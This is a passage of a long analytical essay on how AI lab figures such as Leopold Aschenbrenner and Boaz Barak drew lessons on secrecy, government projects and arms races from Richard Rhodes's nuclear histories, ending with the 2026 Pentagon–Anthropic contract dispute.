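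OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information cited one unnamed source who said the reason was alleged leaking, but they could not establish what had leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his account to Patel in June. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the personnel department formally warned him after he took his concerns to the board, and that he later faced questions about his team's loyalty to the company. NDTV quotes him as saying that the supposed leak was a document he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called common practice. He also said OpenAI had made it explicit that "the security memo was a major reason for my being fired."

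In *OpenAI #8*, a long summary of the affair, the blogger Zvi adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign. Zvi warned that this was one side of the story, and noted that OpenAI had not answered it in more than a week. In July, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". According to CryptoSlate, she also disputed his description of the company's security, and said OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

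These accounts conflict on the motive but agree on much of the rest. A company can fire an employee for a leak it would have overlooked if the employee had not just embarrassed it in front of the board. An outsider can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the memo and the shared document.

Aschenbrenner advocates secrecy, but he lost his job at OpenAI over a leak. If his account is right, his firing shows how security rules give managers a reason to act against people who complain. The military likewise stopped Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge on the ground that its wording revealed too much. The rules Aschenbrenner later recommended would strengthen the power he thinks OpenAI misused against him. They include constant monitoring of AI researchers, less freedom to leave and the threat of prison for leaking.

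### What he takes from Rhodes

Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, with a passage from Rhodes about a 1939 meeting in Eugene Wigner's office. Szilard described measurements suggesting that each fission released at least two neutrons. Edward Teller recalled that they tried to persuade Niels Bohr to keep such results from the Nazis. Bohr replied that they would never succeed in producing nuclear energy and that secrecy must never enter physics. Later in the chapter, two footnotes also cite Rhodes, one for Szilard's reputation as the "leading apostle of secrecy" and the other for his quarrel with Enrico Fermi over graphite.

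As an epigraph, the passage makes Bohr look wrong. He was wrong about whether a bomb was feasible, but he had good reason to doubt it, because he thought building one would require turning the whole country into a factory. Teller recalled Bohr later telling him that the Americans had done exactly that. Aschenbrenner quotes Bohr's objection to secrecy from the year when it looked most naive, but Rhodes also covers at length Bohr's 1944 campaign to tell Stalin about the bomb.

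He wants labs to protect two things. The first is a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. He compares stealing them to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is fair and even understates his point, because a spy with a bomb design still needed plutonium and a factory, while anyone with enough computers could run stolen weights immediately.

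Aschenbrenner argues that labs must also protect "algorithmic secrets", the methods that get a better model out of the same hardware. He estimates that these methods improve efficiency by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year, so four years of them would be worth a hundredfold increase in computing power. In June 2024 he thought that labs were already inventing the methods behind AGI and that these would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

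Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would leave time for safety. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend six months making sure that a superintelligence was safe, but with only one or two months it would have to race. This gives people who worry more about AI than about China a reason to want secrecy too. Toby Ord estimates that key wartime ideas leaked within two months to two years, which is discouraging because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the upper end of that range.

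### Graphite, boron and heavy water

His main historical example is the measurement of how readily graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons down. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are far more likely to split uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Engineers place the moderator between the lumps of uranium, and the neutrons lose energy by bouncing off its atoms. Slowing a neutron in graphite takes more than a hundred collisions, so graphite works only if carbon atoms hardly ever absorb one.

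Fermi's measurements at Columbia showed that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to work as a moderator in a reactor. Szilard wanted the result kept secret. He recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" and thought the idea absurd, but Fermi eventually agreed not to publish.

In early 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, made the same measurement, got a figure that was too high and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The usual explanation is boron, a common impurity in industrial graphite. Atom for atom, boron captures slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so five boron atoms per million are enough to double the absorption. Szilard knew this and pressed American suppliers for purer graphite. The German project turned to heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen, which is an excellent moderator but was very scarce.

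Aschenbrenner says in his chapter that the Germans had no American result to check Bothe's against, so they took "a decisive wrong path" that doomed their bomb. He cites Rhodes for the quarrel between Szilard and Fermi but gives no source for the German half of the story, although his argument depends mostly on that half.

He also writes that Fermi had found a moderator for a bomb, which is a slip. A bomb works with fast neutrons and has no moderator. Moderators are used in reactors, which mattered because they turn uranium-238 into plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used separated uranium-235 and needed no reactor. Bothe's mistake therefore obstructed only one of two routes to a bomb, and Germany did not come close to succeeding by the other either.

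### Whether secrecy decided the outcome

Fermi's figure could have changed the result only if the Germans had noticed it, believed it and then paid for what it made possible.

They might not have noticed, since they seem to have missed the accurate Soviet measurements of 1940. They also had a correction from within Germany, where Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, pointed to the impurities in 1941. The historian Mark Walker argues that Army Ordnance, which then ran the project, knew that sufficiently pure carbon would work but judged it too expensive, since heavy water was available from a plant in occupied Norway. If Walker is right, the Germans chose heavy water partly because of cost, and an American paper would have done little to change that.

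Heavy water was a workable alternative to graphite. A German trial reactor used it to achieve a net gain of neutrons before the Americans did, and an American heavy-water reactor ran near Chicago in 1944. Germany struggled to get enough heavy water because it relied on a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers kept attacking. This shortage is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's version, because a graphite programme would not have depended on that plant.

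But even with a working reactor, Germany would have had most of the work left to do. The United States took about three years and seven months to go from deciding on a full-scale effort, in December 1941, to its first test. At the same speed, a German effort that started in June 1942, when the leadership considered one, would have produced a bomb in January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered. If it had started in January 1941, with the right figure for graphite, the date would have been August 1944. German success was therefore possible, but it would have required the government to put the bomb ahead of the V-2 rocket and then build an industry under air raids.

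Katja Grace's judgement that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across possible outcomes, seems about right, and "doomed" is much too strong. But secrecy didn't have to be decisive to be sensible. Withholding one paper did almost no harm, and publishing it might have helped Hitler, even if the chance was small.

Locking down an AI lab is much more burdensome. Aschenbrenner uses a 10 per cent slowdown as an illustration and says that keeping an advantage at 90 per cent of the speed is better than having everything stolen. He is right, but he is comparing secrecy that works with openness that gives everything away. The difference between partial secrecy and partial leakage would be smaller.

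Aschenbrenner expected the next paradigm to include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and it was one of the methods he hoped to keep secret. The release of OpenAI's o1 has since tested whether such secrecy could work. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length, released it in September 2024, and kept the method to itself. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published how it had trained it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if it had, those outputs came from a product on public sale, and background checks on OpenAI's staff would not have protected them.

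### From locked labs to a government project

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks security alone would justify government control, because only a government can vet employees as an intelligence agency does, imprison people for leaking secrets and defend data centres from a foreign power. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even if a private lab ran a crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if that were its first priority.

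Aschenbrenner has other reasons for wanting a government project. He doesn't want a chief executive, or the board of a non-profit, to command something like a nuclear arsenal. He expects decisions about safety to resemble wartime decisions, made with ambiguous data and little time. He also thinks only a government could organise an alliance of democracies and stop other countries from building their own superintelligence.

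Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government project to begin by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. AI systems would take over AI research in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would follow by 2030. He allows for alternatives to nationalisation. The government might treat the labs as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs might merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

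Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but adds that if the project is inevitable, it had better come early. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes him as both calling for a new Manhattan Project and expecting one.

Aschenbrenner thinks governments act late and then very fast. His precedent for the timing is the two years between Einstein's letter and the full effort of December 1941, when officials moved so slowly that Szilard thought they had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in early 2020, when American leaders dismissed Covid and then shut down the country within weeks. Both cases support his view, but in both an emergency forced governments to act, and he has to assume that AI will cause one.

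The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent for the claim that AI needs a government project. In 1941 only a government could pay for a bomb. The New Atlantis says that the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output would equal about $100 billion today, roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with private partners. Since companies can already spend on that scale, the argument for state partnership in AI has to rest on security and control.

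The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* describes a page from the project's history, written in 1944, in which officials claimed that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos that year. The same organisation reports more than 1,500 leaks from the project. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect but argues that no one else has the means to do better. That may be true, but officials guarding a government AI project might not know their security had failed, just as those guarding the bomb did not.

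Controlling the project is a harder problem, because secrecy interferes with oversight. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to command a superintelligence because courts, elections and legislatures have restrained government power for centuries. Most of those restraints did not apply to the bomb during the war, since few members of Congress knew about it. He sees the problem, and suggests in a footnote that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. He adds that even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project. This is true of Truman, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, sat on the small group that advised Roosevelt on it.

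Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies, but its history shows how secrecy can damage such an agreement. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

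By early October 2026 Washington had no such project, and the labs remained separate private companies. Aschenbrenner's timetable has not yet run out, since it extends to 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's audit of Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where most of his predictions had failed or the opposite had happened. For instance, he expected Washington to tighten security, but it loosened its export controls. Dubach suggests that political coalitions develop less predictably than data centres. The bomb's history also suggests this, since physicists in several countries had similar ideas but their governments made very different decisions.

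### The call to the desert

Aschenbrenner also gives his readers a part in the story. In the chapter on the government project, he includes a photograph of Oppenheimer and Groves, imagines the researchers who "get the call", and ends with "See you in the desert, friends." In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he says that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and that he knows everyone who could plausibly run the project, either directly or through one acquaintance.

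He opens that chapter with James Chadwick, the British physicist who wrote the MAUD report of 1941. That spring, Chadwick realised that a bomb was inevitable because every country would think of it before long. He had many sleepless nights and began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later. He both dreaded the bomb and believed it was inevitable, and he kept working. Aschenbrenner asks for the same response, which he calls duty.

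Aschenbrenner treats duty as serving the project. He says almost nothing about Chicago in 1945, where Szilard, whom he presents as a champion of secrecy, spent the last months of the war trying to get around the secrecy rules. He also leaves out Joseph Rotblat, who quit the Manhattan Project. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a Common Dreams article objecting to a Department of Energy post that called for one, quotes Rotblat's later verdict that the nuclear age was "conceived in secrecy" and that one state had taken it over for political dominance before it was born. Aschenbrenner's proposal for "reduced freedom to leave" would give researchers who answer his call reason to worry about what happens if they change their minds.

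### Declaring a race

Aschenbrenner's critics mostly accept that governments will take an interest in AI, but some think his way of describing the contest will make it worse. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his story is "performative", meaning that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a dangerous world more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how governments responded to threats to humanity in the twentieth century and found that they failed to remove those threats when a narrative of defending the nation through force and deterrence prevailed over one of protecting everyone.

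If American officials announce that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the world, Chinese officials would be reckless to ignore them. China then speeds up, which confirms the American fear. *Are you really in a race?* warned in 2022 about joining a race that doesn't exist. According to this objection, a country can also start a race by announcing one.

There is some evidence that the essay influenced the debate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on more than 100 interviews, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner. A congressional advisory commission on China recommended something similar in November 2024. But a forecast can be influential because it is right, and Chinese officials did not need his essay to find out what American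 labs said about AGI.

History only partly supports this objection. Stalin ordered his crash programme after Hiroshima, so the American bomb did help to produce the rival that Americans later feared. But the United States had kept its project secret, and Bohr had expected a Soviet bomb in any case. The hydrogen bomb is a better example of an announced race.

### The case for the later books

Aschenbrenner compares AGI to the atomic bomb, which did in one flash what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which could destroy a country. He thinks many of the Cold War's absurdities came from replacing atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without changing the war plans. He cites Daniel Ellsberg for this rather than Rhodes, who wrote a book about the hydrogen bomb, *Dark Sun* (1995).

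The essay seems to have brought Rhodes's first book new readers, though the book already had a following in AI a year earlier. At least one person who noticed the renewed interest recommends *Dark Sun* as the closer parallel. It describes two great powers, one of them communist, scaling up a technology that both already understand, whereas in 1945 only the United States had a working bomb programme of any size. It also describes secrets leaking from the leading laboratory and a shortage of computing power holding up the work.

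*Dark Sun* gives Aschenbrenner better evidence for secrecy than the graphite story does. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, mentioned about 3,000 pages of new espionage material in a letter of September 1944, and a Soviet physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war found some 10,000 pages in its safes. According to stories told inside the Soviet programme, Kurchatov would silently compare his theorists' calculations with papers from his safe and send the theorists back to try again. Espionage gave him a check on his colleagues' work that the Germans lacked when they accepted Bothe's figure.

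The same book describes transfers that a policy focused on spies would miss. Under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme, the United States sent the Soviet Union goods and services worth $11 billion, including whole factories with their drawings and manuals. Soviet officials legally bought copies of American patents, and the shipping lists include several hundred pounds of uranium compounds. A government that locked down its AI labs while selling advanced chips abroad could repeat this mistake.

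Rhodes also describes how the United States decided to race for the hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, a committee of leading scientists that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Rabi unanimously advised against a crash programme to build it. They thought American restraint would make a Soviet attempt less likely, and that existing atomic bombs were enough to deter one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the country would be in an intolerable position if only its enemy had the weapon. Truman cut the discussion short and announced the programme on 31 January 1950. Rabi never forgave him for telling the world that America would build a hydrogen bomb when nobody knew how to make one.

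Rabi's complaint is close to the critics' case against Aschenbrenner, but Truman's announcement did not create the Soviet programme. Soviet physicists had been working on thermonuclear weapons since the late 1940s. The episode better illustrates how badly officials can misjudge a rival when they are frightened. In 1950 an American general estimated that the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one. At the end of that year the Soviet Union had five atomic bombs and the United States had 298.

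*Dark Sun* also includes a warning about scaling up that applies closely to Aschenbrenner's analogy, since he expects AI systems to go from human level to far beyond it in about a year. The experts at Los Alamos already had a working hydrogen bomb and were building a better one when they underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test. They had missed a reaction in lithium-7, which made up 60 per cent of the lithium in the fuel. Radioactive coral fell on a ship carrying physicists thirty miles away.

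Another reader, who works on AI governance, drew lessons from *Arsenals of Folly* (2007), Rhodes's third book on nuclear weapons, which covers the later arms race. The book begins with Chernobyl and describes Soviet officials who falsified estimates of reactor accidents, even in the figures that engineering students learned. Their example is a useful caution about any state project that assesses its own safety in secret. The same reader thinks Rhodes exaggerates when he turns from events to their consequences. Rhodes cites a study in which nuclear powers lost disputes with non-nuclear countries about as often as they won, but that overlooks disputes the weaker countries never dared to start.

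The book's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is the part most relevant to Aschenbrenner's hope that America can lead and then enforce a settlement. Rhodes reports that the Soviet negotiator, while agreeing to withdraw the missiles, told his American counterpart that the United States would never do this to his country again. A military build-up of about 25 years followed, though most people remember the crisis as the scare that led to the hotline and the test-ban treaty.

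## Boaz Barak and other readers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, read Rhodes's book on holiday in 2023 and posted his notes on Windows on Theory on 16 August, ten months before Aschenbrenner published his case for locking down the labs. Barak came to nearly the opposite view of secrecy. His notes seem to be the fullest account that anyone now at a frontier lab has given of what they took from Rhodes.

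Barak's website lists him as a Harvard professor and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, working on alignment and safety. It doesn't say when he joined OpenAI, but he probably did so after writing the essay, which doesn't mention the company and reads like the work of an academic catching up on a book that others had praised. The essay belongs in the third grade of evidence, a stated lesson, because it shows that a safety researcher employed by OpenAI has read Rhodes closely and drawn definite conclusions. It doesn't show whether his colleagues have read the book.

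### Barak on cost and inevitability

Barak starts with the factories, whereas most AI readers talk about Rhodes's physicists. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and when it ran short of copper for its electromagnetic separation plant, the Treasury lent it 15,000 tons of silver. He puts the total cost at $2 billion, almost 1 per cent of GDP. This percentage compares several years of spending with one year's GDP, so it is consistent with Belfield's figure of 0.4 per cent for the peak year.

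Barak thinks most of the Manhattan Project's cost came from hurrying. When there were several possible methods, the project pursued them all at once in case some failed. After the war, other countries could build a bomb for much less. He infers a general rule that the cost of any given advance falls exponentially, taking it from impossible to inevitable over time. The project attempted the bomb just as it was becoming possible.

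This is the only way he says AI is like the bomb. He expects better hardware, engineering and algorithms to make even AGI much easier to build. He notes that training a model of size N currently takes about N pieces of data and about N operations on each, or N² in all, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the computation. But the model learns only a small, fixed amount from each piece of data, so he sees no reason why processing it should take longer in a larger model. The argument is informal and doesn't prove that a method requiring less computation exists.

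Barak concludes that pauses are unlikely to make a long-term difference. They might create an "overhang", in which several companies or countries become able to build the same system at about the same time. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it at once. Belfield thought such a delay might have helped, but Barak says it is hard to know in advance whether having several builders would be good or bad.

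The weak point in Barak's rule is that the bomb became cheaper partly because the United States had already paid for the first one. Later builders knew that it worked, and the Soviet Union had stolen much of the design. The price would have fallen more slowly with time alone. The journalist Karen Hao makes a similar point about AI in her book *Empire of AI*. According to Wink's (2025) notes on the book, a Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received over $1 billion for such work without a clear purpose. Hao concludes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable." She and Barak could both be right, since he mainly describes what happens in the long run and she describes who paid to make it happen early.

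Barak also calls the bomb "truly" inevitable because scientists in six countries saw that it was possible once they knew about fission. That supports only the claim that the idea was inevitable, and he warns against treating the rest as "engineering details". Two episodes from 1944 support the warning. The first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down within a day of starting because fission was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. Reactor-made plutonium also turned out to contain an isotope that would set off a simple gun-type bomb too early, so Los Alamos had to develop implosion, which squeezes the metal with explosives.

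Barak attributes the project's success to a "critical mass" of talented people exchanging ideas. This explanation fits the work on implosion better than the work at Hanford. The reactor there could be restarted with more fuel because the chemical company DuPont, out of caution, had insisted on a third more fuel channels than the physicists wanted.

He was also struck that the government committed itself based on scientists' calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction, while spying on the same scientists because it distrusted their politics. He says the government "fully trusted" their science, which is a little strong, since a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the case three times in 1941. He doesn't apply this lesson to AI.

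### Barak on secrecy

Barak added a paragraph on secrecy on 25 August, nine days after posting the essay. The expanded passage describes a project kept secret from the public but not from America's adversaries. Physicists in Germany, Russia and Japan, he writes, noticed that their American colleagues had vanished from the journals and deduced that a major project was under way. Soviet spies then supplied the details.

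This is right about the Soviet Union but doubtful for Germany and Japan. One of the essay's two epigraphs comes from an April 1942 letter in which the physicist Georgi Flerov, who had noticed the silence, urged Stalin to start work on uranium. German physicists interned at Farm Hall, an English country house, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. A Japanese naval committee concluded in 1943 that even the United States would probably not manage to build a bomb during the war. Secrecy seems to have worked quite well against America's enemies, though badly against its Soviet ally.

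Barak distinguishes between secrecy about general facts and secrecy about specific details. He argues that keeping the general facts hidden did not prevent an arms race, and that Bohr and others were right to want more openness about them. Specific details were more valuable. Information about implosion and reactor poisoning, the problem that stopped the Hanford reactor, helped save the Soviet project about two years, by Rhodes's estimate. The distinction is compatible with part of Aschenbrenner's programme, since a lab could announce what its models can do and still guard the weights and training methods, but Barak doesn't apply it to AI himself.

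Finally, he claims that secrecy probably sped up the arms race after the war, because advocates of the hydrogen bomb used inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities. But the relevant secrets were mostly Soviet, so more American openness would not have corrected the estimates. And according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, the general who produced the most alarming figure in 1950 disregarded good CIA information from German scientists returning from Soviet captivity.

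### Where Barak thinks the comparison fails

Barak writes that the book's eyewitness accounts from Hiroshima show how destructive the bomb was, and he calls it "purely a device of death", but he expresses no similar dread of AI. He argues that a bomb becomes more dangerous as it releases more energy, whereas AI can serve almost any purpose and greater capability sometimes makes it safer, as with self-driving cars. In other fields, such as cybersecurity, greater capability helps both attackers and defenders. Hackers can use AI to find flaws in software, but the software's makers can use it to fix them first, including in obscure features that nobody has had time to check. He thinks it is unclear which side gains more, and he assumes both have equally strong systems. Anthropic did not rely on that assumption when it gave Mythos to selected defenders before anyone else.

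He also rejects Yudkowsky's adage that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, because he thinks it "fetishizes intelligence". Genghis Khan caused a great deal of destruction without physics, and Oppenheimer succeeded as a director partly because he looked after his scientists' feelings, for instance by making time to meet Edward Teller every week. Barak writes that the most intelligent people did not cause the most destruction. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry that a technology could become so easy to use that destroying the world would no longer take unusual intelligence.

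The other difference is that physicists could estimate a bomb's size and force with pen and paper years before they could build one, while nobody can predict much about what AI systems will do beyond the next few benchmarks. Barak complains that people instead rely on opinion polls of scientists and statements that some outcome is X per cent likely, which he calls "cargo cult science". His criticism would apply to the 20 per cent estimate that Roose heard at Anthropic.

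The physicists' early numbers were less reliable than he suggests. Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the uranium needed, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb, which was what mattered. A reader named Misha commented under the essay that AI has no theory comparable to nuclear physics, and that a better analogy would be discovering fission before Newton or Galileo.

Barak is most pessimistic about the hydrogen bomb, which made so little sense to him that he concluded humanity will apparently build any weapon it can. An exception is the 10,000-megaton bomb Teller proposed in 1954, several hundred times as powerful as Castle Bravo, which nobody built. Barak draws a milder conclusion about AI. He thinks regulation will have little effect on what AI systems can eventually do, but that the choices of the first builders could matter a great deal. He points out that it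 wasn't inevitable that the world would have thousands of missiles ready to launch, or only nine nuclear powers.

### Other people at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff have said little else about the book. In April 2024 a New York Times reporter visited the company's library, which Altman had requested and the company had stocked with books its employees suggested. The Star's reprint of the reporter's article, *The old-fashioned library at the heart of the AI boom* (2024), mentions Homer, David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* and a field guide to the birds of Lake Merritt. It doesn't mention Rhodes, but it names too few of the books to show whether the library has his.

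The most vivid story that sounds like Los Alamos is about Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2025), drawing on excerpts from Hao's book, reports that he told his team in 2023, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments everywhere to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, though he assured the team that entering the bunker would be optional. Nobody reports that Sutskever compared this plan to the Manhattan Project, so the story doesn't reach even the second grade. He also wanted to keep governments out, which is nearly the reverse of the Army's aim of protecting its own secrets by putting physicists on a mesa in New Mexico.

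Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, relaying a New Yorker investigation, reports that in 2017 Page Hedley, an ethics adviser at OpenAI, suggested an international body to avoid an arms race like the nuclear one. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, responded with the idea of playing China, Russia and other powers against each other, perhaps through a bidding war. Hedley recalled the reasoning as, in effect, "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Jack Clark, then the policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called the plan a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side has reason to compete although all would be better off if none did.

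OpenAI disputes that anyone took the idea seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, but former employees say it was real. The wording about nuclear weapons is Hedley's reconstruction of what Brockman seemed to think, so it is weak evidence of Brockman's view of history. It would also be a bad lesson to draw from that history, because nobody auctioned the first bombs. The nearest thing to a market came decades later, when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, which few people would call a success.

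Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk in May 2015, as the journalist Andrew Marantz recounts in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. According to Marantz, the researchers best able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, so Altman recruited them by saying that he was frightened too and by offering them the chance to be the good guys at a non-profit that might not match Google's pay. Roose found a similar mood at Anthropic, but nothing in Marantz's account suggests that the researchers' fear depended on reading Rhodes.

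### Google and DeepMind

The evidence from Google comes mostly from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby on how Hassabis hoped to gather elite scientists in a secluded centre to build a safe superintelligence. Mallaby describes the idea as a mixture of the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about Ender, a gifted boy trained to win a war against aliens. According to the review, Hassabis identifies strongly with Ender, so there is better evidence that the novel influenced him than that any history of the bomb did.

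Hassabis's plan depended on having only one team, and it failed when Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Mallaby writes that they had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then used what they heard to compete with DeepMind. The Manhattan Project never faced a rival team in the United States, because the government controlled the uranium and could jail anyone who talked, powers that DeepMind lacked. The reviewer thinks Mallaby leans towards seeing a race as inevitable but, citing the nuclear treaties, isn't persuaded.

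Mallaby also retells a 2015 exchange between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know* notes that Mallaby uses Oppenheimer's line about doing whatever is "technically sweet". Hinton was probably echoing that line deliberately. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer in answer to such questions, though the paper added that he no longer did.

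Hinton made the comparison explicitly, and he was working on the technology himself. Oppenheimer's original remark is less comfortable than Hinton's use of it implies. Oppenheimer was explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb by 1951, after a better design appeared. As *Notes on Dark Sun* observes, his objections in 1949 had been strategic and moral, and it is hard to see how a better design could have answered them. In the same testimony he said he didn't think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, which overlooks Rotblat's departure. The remark is therefore a poor justification for continuing, though perhaps an honest description of why people do. There is no sign that Hinton learned it from Rhodes.

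### Different habits or different access

The record outside Anthropic is thin, perhaps partly because reporters had less access. OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years after her critical 2019 profile, and later withdrew an invitation for her to interview employees at its headquarters, according to The Nation (2025). Roose spent weeks at Anthropic and could hear what people talked about at lunch. But Hao did interview some 90 current and former OpenAI employees, and CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works, says he spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Hao and Mallaby were writing about power, money and the people in charge, and may never have asked what the engineers were reading.

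Chance also affected which readers we know about. Anthropic's order of 100 copies became public because a reporter visited Rhodes at home, and an equally keen book club at Google might have gone unnoticed if it hadn't invited him to speak. Rhodes doesn't mention other labs, which is slight evidence that none of them invited him. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, written by someone who works on AI governance outside the companies, reports that the book has had "lots of attention in AI circles" and guesses that developers like it because so much of it is about doing science and thinking about the consequences. People at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do both, so it would be surprising if only people at Anthropic read it.

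The evidence that staff like Rhodes's book is strongest at Anthropic, but the two most detailed published readings of it come from people with ties to OpenAI. Aschenbrenner wrote his after the company dismissed him, and Barak apparently wrote his before he joined. They disagree about secrecy and about how much AI resembles the bomb, so finding more readers at OpenAI would not show that the company had learned any particular lesson from the book.

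## The Pentagon dispute and the calls to slow AI development in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. The company refused, lost its Pentagon contracts and sued. Within weeks commentators were comparing the dispute to the atomic bomb, because the people who had built a powerful technology disagreed with their government about its use. In the summer and autumn, employees of AI companies began to publicly question the pace of their own work.

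### What Anthropic supplied and what it withheld

Before the dispute, Anthropic had willingly supplied Claude to the American government. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

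Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Officials don't seem to have minded them at first, since the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency, after 18 months of vetting, gave the company a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), issued a memorandum on 9 January 2026 requiring such a clause in the department's AI contracts. In it, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

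Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different kind of reason for each. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can already buy, without a warrant, records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. A single record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do so for the whole population. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have ruled out what he feared.

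His objection to fully autonomous weapons was practical, unlike the moral objection in Szilard's petition, and could lapse if models became more reliable. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

### The deadline

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage the military. Or he might use the Defense Production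 Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

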